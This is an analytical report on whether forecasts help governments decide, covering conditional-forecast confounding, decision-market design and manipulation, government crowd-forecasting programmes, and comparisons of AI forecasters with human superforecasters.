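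### Accurate forecasts that mislead

An obvious approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, which predict an outcome assuming that some condition is met. Prediction markets can produce them by refunding all bets if the condition is not met. Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, suggests comparing the market's estimates of the chance of war if the US moves troops and if it does not. He uses the term "futarchy" for a system of government in which such estimates decide policy.

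The two estimates can differ for reasons unrelated to the measure's effect. Suppose a government is considering emergency loans for small firms, and the harm it fears is a wave of bankruptcies. There is a 40 per cent chance of bad times. The government adopts the loans in 80 per cent of bad times and 25 per cent of good times. The loans cut the chance of harm from 60 to 50 per cent in bad times, and from 20 to 10 per cent in good times. The table shows what happens in 1,000 equally likely futures.

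| | Futures with loans | Of which harm | Futures without loans | Of which harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad times | 320 | 160 | 80 | 48 |
| Good times | 150 | 15 | 450 | 90 |
| Total | 470 | 175 (37%) | 530 | 138 (26%) |

The loans reduce the chance of harm by 10 percentage points in good times and bad, so it would be 26 per cent if the government always adopted them and 36 per cent if it never did. Yet forecasters will rightly say that harm is more likely if the government adopts the loans, because adoption is a sign of bad times. Times are bad in 68 per cent of the futures with loans and 15 per cent of those without. A minister who read these conditional forecasts as estimates of the loans' effect would scrap a measure that works. Recruiting better forecasters would not prevent this mistake, because the forecasts are already correct.

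The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives a real example from 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. Prices on a play-money market implied an 18 per cent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4 per cent if it did not. A no-fly zone might well have been dangerous in itself, but declaring one would also have shown that NATO's leaders were willing to take risks, and they might then have taken others. Nobody could tell from the prices how much of the gap came from the no-fly zone itself.

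Forecasters would give different answers about the loans if the analyst changed the question, or if the government changed how it decided.

| Supposition | Chance of harm with loans | Chance of harm without loans |
|---|---|---|
| The government decides as usual | 37% | 26% |
| A coin toss decides | 26% | 36% |
| Times are bad | 50% | 60% |
| Times are good | 10% | 20% |
| The government approves the loans, but a lottery may cancel them | 37% | 47% |

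### Deciding by lot

If a coin toss decides whether a policy is adopted, adoption no longer depends on whether times are bad. A government doesn't have to do this often. In Dynomight's version, it first rolls a 20-sided die. On a 1 to 19, the bets are cancelled and the government decides as it likes, with the option of using the market's prices. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides.

Cancelling the other bets matters because, if a coin decided on the loans 5 per cent of the time but every bet stood, the forecasts would hardly change, at 37 and 27 per cent.

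The main objection is that a government must sometimes do what it believes to be wrong, which few would accept on a question of war. Hanson proposes a milder version in *Decision Selection Bias*, in which a lottery cancels about 5 per cent of the changes the government would otherwise have made. In the loans example, this gives the right effect, a fall from 47 to 37 per cent, as long as bets on "no loans" count only when the lottery has cancelled the loans. Even so, some firms would lose loans that ministers had already judged worthwhile.

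Bets that rarely count also give people little reason to do research. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a solution for markets that forecast which scientific findings will hold up when researchers repeat the studies. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of being repeated, the market multiplies the payoffs by 20. Choosing studies by lottery is easy to accept in this case, because repeating an unpromising study harms nobody. But small probabilities make payoffs erratic and expose the organiser to large losses, as Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) point out in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*.

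They may also make it cheap to manipulate prices. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical contractor that bids up the market's estimate of its own work. A coin flip decides 1 per cent of cases, and officials follow the higher price in 80 per cent of the rest. The contractor's influence on officials then wins it the contract 79 per cent of the time, but its bets stand only 0.5 per cent of the time. It could risk about 158 times the contract's value and still break even on average. Other traders could profit by betting against it, but they would have to tie up their money for a payoff that seldom comes.

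The essay also makes the stronger claim that prices stop measuring effects as soon as officials act on them. That concern is less serious than manipulation, and it doesn't apply if only the coin-toss bets count, because what officials do in other cases doesn't affect those bets.

### Holding conditions fixed

An analyst can instead ask for separate forecasts for bad times and good times, each with and without the loans. In both cases, the forecast is 10 points lower with the loans, which is their true effect. Weighting the forecasts by how likely bad and good times are gives 26 per cent with loans and 36 per cent without, the same figures as if a coin toss decided whether to make the loans.

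This works only if the analyst identifies every condition that affects both the government's decision and the outcome. Five conditions, each either present or absent, make 32 combinations, so asking about each with and without the measure takes 64 questions. The analyst must also leave out conditions that the measure itself changes. If the loans work partly by preventing a recession, comparing only futures with a recession would leave out some of their benefit.

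Timing can help a little. If a decision is due next month and forecasters predict bankruptcies two years after it, those bankruptcies cannot have caused the decision. But something ministers know next month could still affect both.

### Letting the market decide

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson says that prices mislead when new information arrives after traders set them and before the decision. He proposes letting officials trade, announcing the moment of decision in advance, and deciding as soon as the prices are available. If ministers might want to delay, waiting is included as one of the options.

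An experiment with two coins shows the problem he wants to avoid. Coin A had a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41 per cent chance of being one that always lands tails. The organiser would flip whichever coin had the higher price when trading closed, pay $1 per contract for heads, and refund bets on the other coin. A day before the close, traders would learn which kind of coin B was. Until then they priced B well above A, although A was likelier to land heads. If B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and traders who had bet on it would get their money back.

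In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Hanson and Dynomight disagree about how much this matters. Hanson thinks governments can avoid the sequence that caused the error. This seems plausible for a central bank with a fixed calendar, but less so for a cabinet that receives secret reports every morning.

Even with perfect timing, traders may have a reason to mislead. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two measures has the better forecast. The market forecast is a 75 per cent chance of success for A and 20 per cent for B. One trader knows that the right figures are 80 and 70. If the market rewards people for reducing the squared error, her expected reward is (0.80 − 0.75)² = 0.0025 for correcting A and (0.70 − 0.20)² = 0.25 for correcting B. The market pays only for forecasts about the adopted measure, so she raises B to 70 and pushes A down to 60. Unless somebody corrects A in time, the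 government adopts B, the worse measure, and she loses no money on her false forecast about A.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that some markets of this kind reward such behaviour even in traders who don't care which option wins. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the known remedy, which is to return to the lottery and give every option some chance of adoption.

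Wang and Pfeiffer propose to avoid the lottery by scoring forecasters against something other than the outcome. A ministry could commission a private engineering assessment of one of the options, ask forecasters to predict its findings, and then choose freely. The assessment is available whatever the ministry decides, so forecasters can't improve their scores by steering the choice. But the method requires the assessment's errors to be independent of the forecasters' errors. If the engineer and the forecasters all trust the same faulty flood map, the forecasters will score well for repeating its mistakes. Wang and Pfeiffer tested the method only in computer simulations.

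### Questions nobody can score for years

The simplest remedy is to ask people directly what difference a policy would make. If a randomised experiment is under way, researchers can check the answers against its result, but without one there may never be a result to score them against.

The Forecasting Research Institute took the direct approach in a survey on how AI will affect the US economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Respondents forecast economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050, first using their own expectations about AI and then assuming that progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid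 scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median forecast for 2050 | Annual growth | Annual growth if AI progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force | Same share if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

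The scenarios show what the economists disagree about, though nobody can yet say who is right. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for only 0.3 per cent of the total variance in their forecasts of growth in 2030, while disagreement about what would happen within a scenario accounts for 16.1 per cent. Nearly all the rest is individual economists' own uncertainty. A ministry that wanted to narrow the range of forecasts would therefore do better to study how quickly firms adopt AI than to commission more forecasts of AI progress. Some of the 16.1 per cent may be misunderstanding, since two economists could interpret "rapid" differently.

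Confounding can also affect forecasts conditional on the scenarios. Economists expect labour-force participation to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and to 59.2 per cent if it is slow. Karger and colleagues use the 4.2-point gap to estimate that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs. They warn that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from the others in more than AI, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of AI alone.

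They asked directly about the effects of six policies, telling people to consider each policy in isolation and ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. This instruction removes the confounding if people follow it. The median economist expected retraining for displaced workers to raise participation in 2030 by half a point, or by a full point if AI progress was rapid.

Even agreement on the forecast would not have settled which policy to choose. Of the six policies, economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation most, but only 14 per cent of them supported it, compared with 57 per cent of the public. The two groups differed much less in their economic forecasts than in their preferences.

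The researchers could not pay for accuracy on questions about 2050, so they paid people for their time and offered prizes for the best explanations. The prizes reward careful reasoning, but also reasoning that merely sounds good. The sample is another weakness, because it includes only 121 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, or about one in forty.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) suggests in its survey summary that the 2030 forecasts will show whose predictions to trust more. They will help, but one surprise about AI could again determine most of the scores. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance. That may already be out of date, because members of another expert panel gave it higher chances in February 2026, and Todd later found that nearly all forecasters had underestimated AI progress. That panel's economic forecasts, however, were little different.

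### Which market questions help anyone decide?

Public prediction markets already provide forecasts on thousands of questions, which officials could look up for free. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) covered about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, most of them from January 2024 to early March 2026. The author judged 6,797 of them potentially useful and sorted these by how they could help.

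| Use | Markets | Money traded | What the author found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks, such as a military strike | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | News media, energy traders and shipping firms have a use for them |
| Forecasting policy, such as a ban on TikTok | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A few famous questions dominate; 196 markets on tariffs are the most valuable |
| Interpreting news, such as its effect on the risk of recession | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | 85 per cent of the money is on US interest rates, which other sources already forecast |
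| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | Two-thirds of the money is on the Epstein files |
| Producing new information, such as which company will lead in AI | Dozens on AI | $25 million | Too poor in quality to guide a decision |

The author found both plenty of trading and clear demand for only one use, risk monitoring. Even there, markets followed stories already big enough to attract traders. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 questions drew an average of only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, traders on one of these questions put the chance that German cases would pass a certain level at 3 per cent, and cases then passed it.

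More trading was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. The useful markets had not become more accurate since early 2025. The author runs a company that provides AI forecasts, which creates an interest in finding fault with human markets, and used the company's tools to classify the markets. Looking for public signs of demand would also miss a ministry that watches the prices without saying so.

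Most questions on policy markets are about whether a government will do something. The answers help an importer worried about tariffs, but a minister deciding whether to impose them needs to know what effects they would have. Conditional questions come closer to providing that, and Metaculus has tried them. Asterisk reports that potential users have not taken up the answers, and that serious technical barriers discourage forecasters from taking part.

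## Have governments used crowd forecasts, and did they change decisions?

Thousands of officials in the United States and Britain have taken part in government forecasting programmes since 2010. Some of the forecasts were accurate, but there is hardly any evidence that they changed what governments did. The strongest case comes from the Czech Republic, where several ministries planned support for Ukrainian refugees using a study that included a crowd forecast.

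Accurate forecasts may go unread, and officials who read them may still do what they had already planned. Scoring measures the forecasts' accuracy, and citations in reports show whether anyone used them, but to know whether a forecast changed a decision, we also need to know what officials would have done without it.

| Programme | Status in late 2026 | Were the forecasts accurate? | Did officials use them? | Did a decision change? |
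|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies' market, 2010–2020 | Closed | Probably more than written reports | Rarely | No reported case |
| Cosmic Bazaar, UK, from 2020 | Unclear | Unclear | Many took part, but use of the results is unclear | No reported case |
| INFER, later the RAND Forecasting Initiative, from 2022 | Closed | Selected forecasters beat the wider crowd | Researchers and some officials received them | No reported case |
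| Czech Priorities' work with public bodies, from 2022 | Unclear | Yes, on refugees | Yes, on refugees | Probably, on refugees |

### A market inside the intelligence agencies

The first American attempt was a market in geopolitical events, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dropped in 2003 soon after it began, amid controversy about betting on national security. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), a report for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, recounts the episode.

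In 2010 the intelligence agencies launched their own prediction market on a classified network, where officials traded points instead of money. Goldstein and colleagues compared this market's prices with the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. Over ten years, about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, asked 25 national security professionals why the agencies had used the market so little. One of them estimated that analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports in total.

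The market was probably more accurate than the agencies' written reports. The main evidence comes from 99 questions that researchers drew from 41 classified reports. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points and those inferred from the reports were off by 42.

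But the comparison depended partly on how the five readers interpreted the reports. They had made their own forecasts before opening the reports, and the probabilities they read into the reports tended to resemble those forecasts. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their estimates of what the reports meant differed by at least 50 percentage points. The readers' own forecasts, which they made alone, were not significantly less accurate than the market's, so much of the market's advantage may have come from asking for a number rather than from combining many people's views.

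No agency took permanent responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took charge of it and then handed it back to IARPA, which had helped to launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their job of developing new methods, and funding ran out in 2020. IARPA's public forecasting tournament had no more influence on reports than the market did. Its training materials reached analysts, but none of the 25 interviewees knew of any attempt to put its forecasts into a finished report.

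### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government launched the forecasting site Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, the government was especially interested in long-range forecasts of events that tend to slip down the agenda during a crisis. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. They could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy.

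In Cosmic Bazaar's first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. Only about 200 took part regularly, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). The number of forecasts reached 19,000 by November 2021. By February 2023 the programme involved 2,000 forecasters, according to its American counterpart, INFER (2023). The two programmes had just agreed to compare results on identical questions.

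Ciocca and colleagues suggest Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States. They are impressed by how many departments take part, and expect such a varied crowd to be more accurate. They give no accuracy figures and no example of a decision that the forecasts influenced. The high turnout shows that officials were willing to forecast in their spare moments, as the American market had also shown. The joint questions with INFER, on biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet, closed in January 2024. It is unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar is still running in 2026.

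### From Foretell to an archive

INFER grew out of Foretell, the Georgetown project that forecast US–China tension. The University of Maryland took it over, and its public platform opened in February 2022 with questions on emerging technology and climate change. Ciocca and colleagues expected two more platforms later that year, for civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In February 2024 the programme moved to RAND, which launched it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September (RAND, 2024).

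RAND's (2024) review of that year reported 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions. Its researchers used the platform to study Russian disinformation before the German elections, China's ability to make advanced chipmaking tools, and security in Africa. An unnamed US government body asked for forecasts on trouble spots such as Syria and the South China Sea. RAND expected the results to inform policy proposals and make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events. The review did not name any decision that a forecast had changed.

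RAND also picked out 50 forecasters with strong records, who were consistently more accurate than the wider crowd. This shows that RAND could identify its best forecasters, but not that they knew more than the officials they were meant to help. Testing that would have required forecasts from those officials, or their usual advisers, on the same questions.

In May 2025, RAND still aimed to make the initiative the world's leading crowd forecasting organisation on policy questions (RAND, 2025). *Forecasting Like a Pro*, RAND's interview with one of its top forecasters, suggests that the initiative was still running at the end of the year. It has since closed, leaving an online archive. By the time it closed, 3,433 people had made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, and RAND had scored 298 of the questions. The closing notice gives no reason.

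### Asking Czech ministries what they needed

Czech Priorities, a non-profit organisation, started with the officials who might use the forecasts. Working with Metaculus, it formed 15 partnerships, mostly with Czech ministries and other public bodies, and published preliminary findings in early 2023. The topics included the demand for teachers, personal insolvency and the supply of forensic experts. Czech Priorities deliberately avoided foreign policy and intelligence.

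Each partnership began with several meetings to find out what the officials needed. The team then asked an average of about 100 forecasters two to four questions and gave them three weeks to discuss and answer them. The officials received a written report with the combined forecasts and the main factors behind them, then met with the team to discuss how to use it.

Fewer policy questions were suitable for forecasting than the team had expected. The forecasts that made a difference were often about very specific indicators, which took so much research that many forecasters lost interest. Officials seldom acted on forecasts about broader topics, though they might find them generally useful or welcome them as support for an argument they were already making. Forecasts were more likely to be useful if they fed into work already under way.

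Officials spent a lot of time writing the questions, and Czech Priorities worried that those who had no immediate use for the answers would turn against forecasting. It learned to discuss a ministry's needs before explaining what a forecasting question looks like. Sometimes another method suited the problem better, such as working through several scenarios or looking for early signs of change.

Czech Priorities also struggled to keep its forecasters, and the number active each week fell from about 160 to about 40 over six months. It therefore planned to find good forecasters through tournaments with attractive, short-term questions, and to have a group of more than 30 proven forecasters answer ministry officials' questions, including dull ones, quickly.

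This is a sensible plan, though the team hadn't tried it when it published its findings. RAND's experience with its 50 selected forecasters supports it, as do the results from small teams of superforecasters in the intelligence tournament. It also suits governments, because a ministry with a decision due on Friday can't wait three weeks for a contest to finish. But a small group is more likely to lack knowledge of a particular subject, so it would still need access to specialists.

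### The refugee forecast

The best evidence of influence comes from a forecast that Czech Priorities organised when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Widely quoted estimates suggested that tens of thousands of refugees would reach the Czech Republic by the end of the year. The forecasters expected many more, and the team used their answers to create two scenarios, with 300,000 and 500,000 refugees. In the end, more than 430,000 came.

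Czech Priorities and another research organisation, PAQ Research, used the scenarios in a study of how to integrate the refugees. Several ministries drew on the study when they designed housing, education and employment programmes. A ministry that expects 300,000 people needs far more school places than one that expects 30,000, so the forecast could plausibly have changed the ministries' plans.

This is still the organisers' own account, and it concerns the use of the whole study, not just the forecast. The ministries would have had to help refugees anyway, and might have raised their estimates as people arrived. Finding out how much the forecast mattered would require comparing the ministries' plans before and after they saw the study.

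### Why the American programmes stalled

Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees how new forecasting programmes could outlast the research stage, and sorted the obstacles they mentioned into five groups. An interviewee could mention more than one.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Office politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
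| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not see how to act on a percentage |
| Doubts about the benefit | 48% | Few people knew how accurate the forecasts had been |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new system |
| Unfamiliar methods | 8% | People did not trust a process they did not understand |

The Perry World House report also describes 25 interviews. The two publications share an author and some nearly identical quotations, so they probably draw on the same conversations and should not count as independent evidence. Most of the interviewees had some connection with forecasting projects and may have been more sympathetic to them than the average official.

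The most basic problem was that nobody had to use the forecasts. One interviewee said, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Ciocca and colleagues note that some earlier programmes had advanced the science without a clear user in mind. Many interviewees thought a senior supporter could solve this. If an under-secretary asked to see the crowd's estimate in every report, analysts would have a reason to include it.

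A supporter would not help much if the questions had little relevance to policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo written for the administration that took office in 2025, explains that IARPA's tournaments were designed to measure accuracy, which required many questions that were easy to write and settle. This made the questions less relevant to policy. One interviewee similarly complained that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

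Another argued that most major foreign policy decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. That is often true. In the earlier example, the €50 million precaution was worth buying at any probability above 5 per cent, so either forecast would have justified it. The difference would matter if the threshold were 30 per cent, but whoever writes the question has to know the threshold. The memo therefore recommends that the officials who will use a forecast help write the question. The Czech project did this and still had trouble getting its forecasts used, so it is unlikely to be enough by itself.

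Analysts also had reasons to see the market as a rival. It gave junior and senior officials' views equal standing, and it could leave a record of who had been wrong. Some analysts ignored it. One had assumed that its users were bored and had no real work.

The Federation of American Scientists blames internal politics for much of the failure and advises agencies to present crowd forecasts as a supplement to traditional analysis. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) take the same position in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, written for RAND. They recommend combining forecasts with methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning. This may make forecasts less threatening, but it gives analysts little reason to cite them.

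Sixty per cent of the interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Ministers could then see where the crowd and the specialists differ, which is often where more research is worthwhile. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality. A less burdensome version would require an explanation only when the disagreement was large enough to affect the decision.

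In 2022 the interviewees put the chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years at 74 per cent on average. They could still be right, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which the Federation of American Scientists had suggested could run the next pilot, is no longer an option.

### Did officials want explanations instead?

Officials may also have needed explanations more than forecasts. IFP quotes Michael Story, a superforecaster, on the experience of Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser. According to Story, Cummings said that some of the most valuable material he received and circulated in government during the COVID-19 pandemic was explanations of what was going on, not forecasts. Officials facing a new disease needed to know how it spread and what might stop it, and they could not learn either from the probability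 that cases would pass a certain number.

This is a second-hand account of one adviser's opinion, but the American interviews partly support it. One interviewee said officials struggled to interpret probabilities without the reasoning behind them. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most people wanted to know how the platform worked or who had taken part, and some wanted the evidence. Yet only two of the 25 named unfamiliar methods as an obstacle. Explanations may matter more to officials who are already considering a forecast than to those who have never looked at one.

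The comparison between the US market and the written reports also suggests that explanations have value. After reading a report, the five analysts sometimes moved their forecasts in the opposite direction from the one it implied. In 32 of 37 such cases, their forecasts became more accurate. They seem to have learned from the report's account of the situation while rejecting its conclusion. The sample is small, and reading the reports did not significantly improve their forecasts overall.

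Forecasting platforms now collect explanations as well as forecasts. People on RAND's platform wrote 183,752 rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts. Czech Priorities gave prizes for the most informative rationales and found this the most effective reward for keeping people involved. An official who doubts a forecast can look up why people made it, which was harder with the market's prices.

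Forecasters on RAND's platform give about 450 reasons per question, far more than an official will read, so somebody has to summarise them. Czech Priorities included such summaries in its reports. It also consulted specialists, some of whom refused to give probabilities or doubted that anyone could. Consulting them probably did little to increase the commissioning officials' trust in the forecasts, but the specialists' names helped when those officials showed the report to colleagues.

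Accuracy scores are also weak evidence that a forecaster's explanation is correct, because people can make a good forecast for a bad reason. In a small RAND contest described in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the most accurate forecaster was not the one with the best explanation. An official who wants to understand a problem should therefore not assume that the most accurate forecaster explains it best.

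Written reasons therefore answer only part of the objection. They make a forecast easier to understand and can reveal an assumption that officials had missed. But a forecaster predicting how many people will be in hospital next month might reasonably point out that admissions have doubled every week so far. That supports the forecast but doesn't show whether closing restaurants would slow the spread. To find out, a minister needs to ask specifically about the effect of closing restaurants, and to ask someone who understands transmission.

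### Policy briefs built on forecasts

In February 2026, the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting launched a competition to connect forecasts with the advice that officials need. The organiser argued that much writing on AI policy describes risks at length but avoids the practical difficulties of dealing with them. An official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

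The centre supplied forecasts for five scenarios involving AI, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and the effects on jobs. Entrants chose a political leader to advise, set out the options and recommended one, using a four-page template similar to those governments use. They submitted 29 briefs, including one on how India could manage its exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips. Judges with experience in fields such as national security, energy and AI policy graded the briefs.

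The organiser sees policy advice as predicting what is likely to happen and how an intervention would change it. The centre's forecasts helped with the first prediction, but the entrants had to make the second themselves. The format at least requires them to explain what the forecast means for the policy choice, an explanation that neither a market price nor a list of rationales provides.

The trial showed that people can turn forecasts into short policy briefs. It had no similar briefs written without forecasts, so it could not show whether the forecasts improved the advice. The centre planned to help the people who wrote the best briefs reach decision-makers, so any influence on policy would come later.

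A stronger test would randomly assign officials to read a brief with the forecasts or the same brief without them. Both groups would record their recommendations before and after reading. If the forecasts mattered, the recommendations of those who saw them should change more, or in a different direction. Governments could collect similar evidence in their ordinary work. The Federation of American Scientists recommends reviewing how forecasts influenced decisions and what happened afterwards. Such reviews would be much easier if officials wrote down what they intended to do before they saw the forecast.

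## Can AI systems now supply these judgements?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones on questions that resolve within a few months, and they answered in minutes instead of weeks. There is much less evidence on whether they can predict the effects of a policy measure. They can also guess what the public values, but these guesses can't replace asking people.

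### From a silicon crowd to a near tie

An AI forecaster is a program built around one or more large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) combined the forecasts of twelve models on 31 yes-or-no questions and compared them with those of 925 people in a three-month tournament. The two crowds did not differ significantly in accuracy, but 31 questions are enough to detect only a large difference. The models also overestimated the probability of "yes", putting it well above 50 per cent on average when about half the answers were "no".

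People were ahead again in further testing. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still outperformed the best model on the ForecastBench benchmark, with a Brier score of 0.081 against the model's 0.101 (lower is better).

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has 500 questions in each round. Half are "dataset" questions, generated from statistical series such as share prices, and half are "market" questions, taken from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

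The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for differences in difficulty between those questions and the newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, since superforecasters usually work in teams. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

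Metaculus has fresher human forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave 99 questions to ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, and to the ten AI forecasters ("bots") that had done best on a separate set of questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each team's answers, mostly by taking the median, and on yes-or-no questions scored the bots by this formula:

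score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

A negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026) published the next season's scores on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column below converts each score into the probability the bots would have put on the right answer if the professionals had put 80 per cent on it.

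| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 80% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

The professionals' lead in 2026 is too small to distinguish from chance. In spring, the margin of error ran from the equivalent of 76 per cent to 82 per cent, so either team could have been better. Individual professionals kept a clearer advantage, with nine of the ten outscoring every bot in spring and four doing so in summer.

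AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. One built by the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to a strict test. Finishing ahead of a thousand people is also easier than it sounds, because only 54 of the 1,130 people in the spring Cup forecast more than three-quarters of the questions.

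### How an AI forecaster works

Most of the leading systems follow much the same steps as a well-run panel:

1. Research: a model breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for each, and discards material that is old or irrelevant.
2. Separate forecasts: several models, or several runs of one model, each produce a probability with reasons.
3. Aggregation: the program takes the median, or another model reads all the reasons and settles on a figure.
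4. Recalibration: the program corrects the result for errors in earlier forecasts.

The last step often uses the equation that Le fitted to market prices, with the AI's forecast in place of the price. If a is zero and b is 1.5, a forecast of 80 per cent becomes 89 per cent. On yes-or-no questions in the first half of 2025, such a correction improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots by an average of 0.016.

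Metaculus runs its own simple bots for comparison. Each searches the news, then answers one prompt five times. The prompt tells the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be yes, and one way it could be no. In 2025 bots this simple still finished near the top. In spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173, behind systems that did more elaborate research.

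*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models news articles made them more accurate on some subjects and less accurate on others. The models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events, or strayed from the question's definitions. A human panel would have a facilitator to catch that last error, and an analyst using an AI system should read its reasons to check for it.

### A forecast for eight dollars

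Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a commercial system from FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it produced a probability of 7 per cent, with reasons and 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody will know for years whether any of them was right. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take several weeks.

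Asking an AI system one question about each of the 96 Dutch climate measures would cost $768, at $8 per question. That is more than Prpić and colleagues paid for both of their crowds, but an AI system can read the background first, which their workers had no time to do.

The savings are largest for an organisation that has to track many questions at once. Anthony Vassalo, co-director of RAND's forecasting initiative, said that human forecasters would need months just to make a first forecast on all of its questions, "let alone update them regularly" (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025). An AI system could redo all the forecasts every morning. It could also answer officials' follow-up questions, which de Neufville thinks could make forecasts much more useful for decisions.

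None of this solves the Czech officials' problem of working out which question to ask, although when forecasts are cheap, a badly chosen question wastes less money.

### Copying the price

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, so a system can score well by repeating that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score this would earn. The benchmark's index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for difficulty, so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always answers 50 per cent scores about 50.

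| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own test models, price hidden | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the test models were barely more accurate than a constant forecast of 50 per cent. They were far more accurate when they saw the price, but would have done better still by submitting it unchanged. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests.

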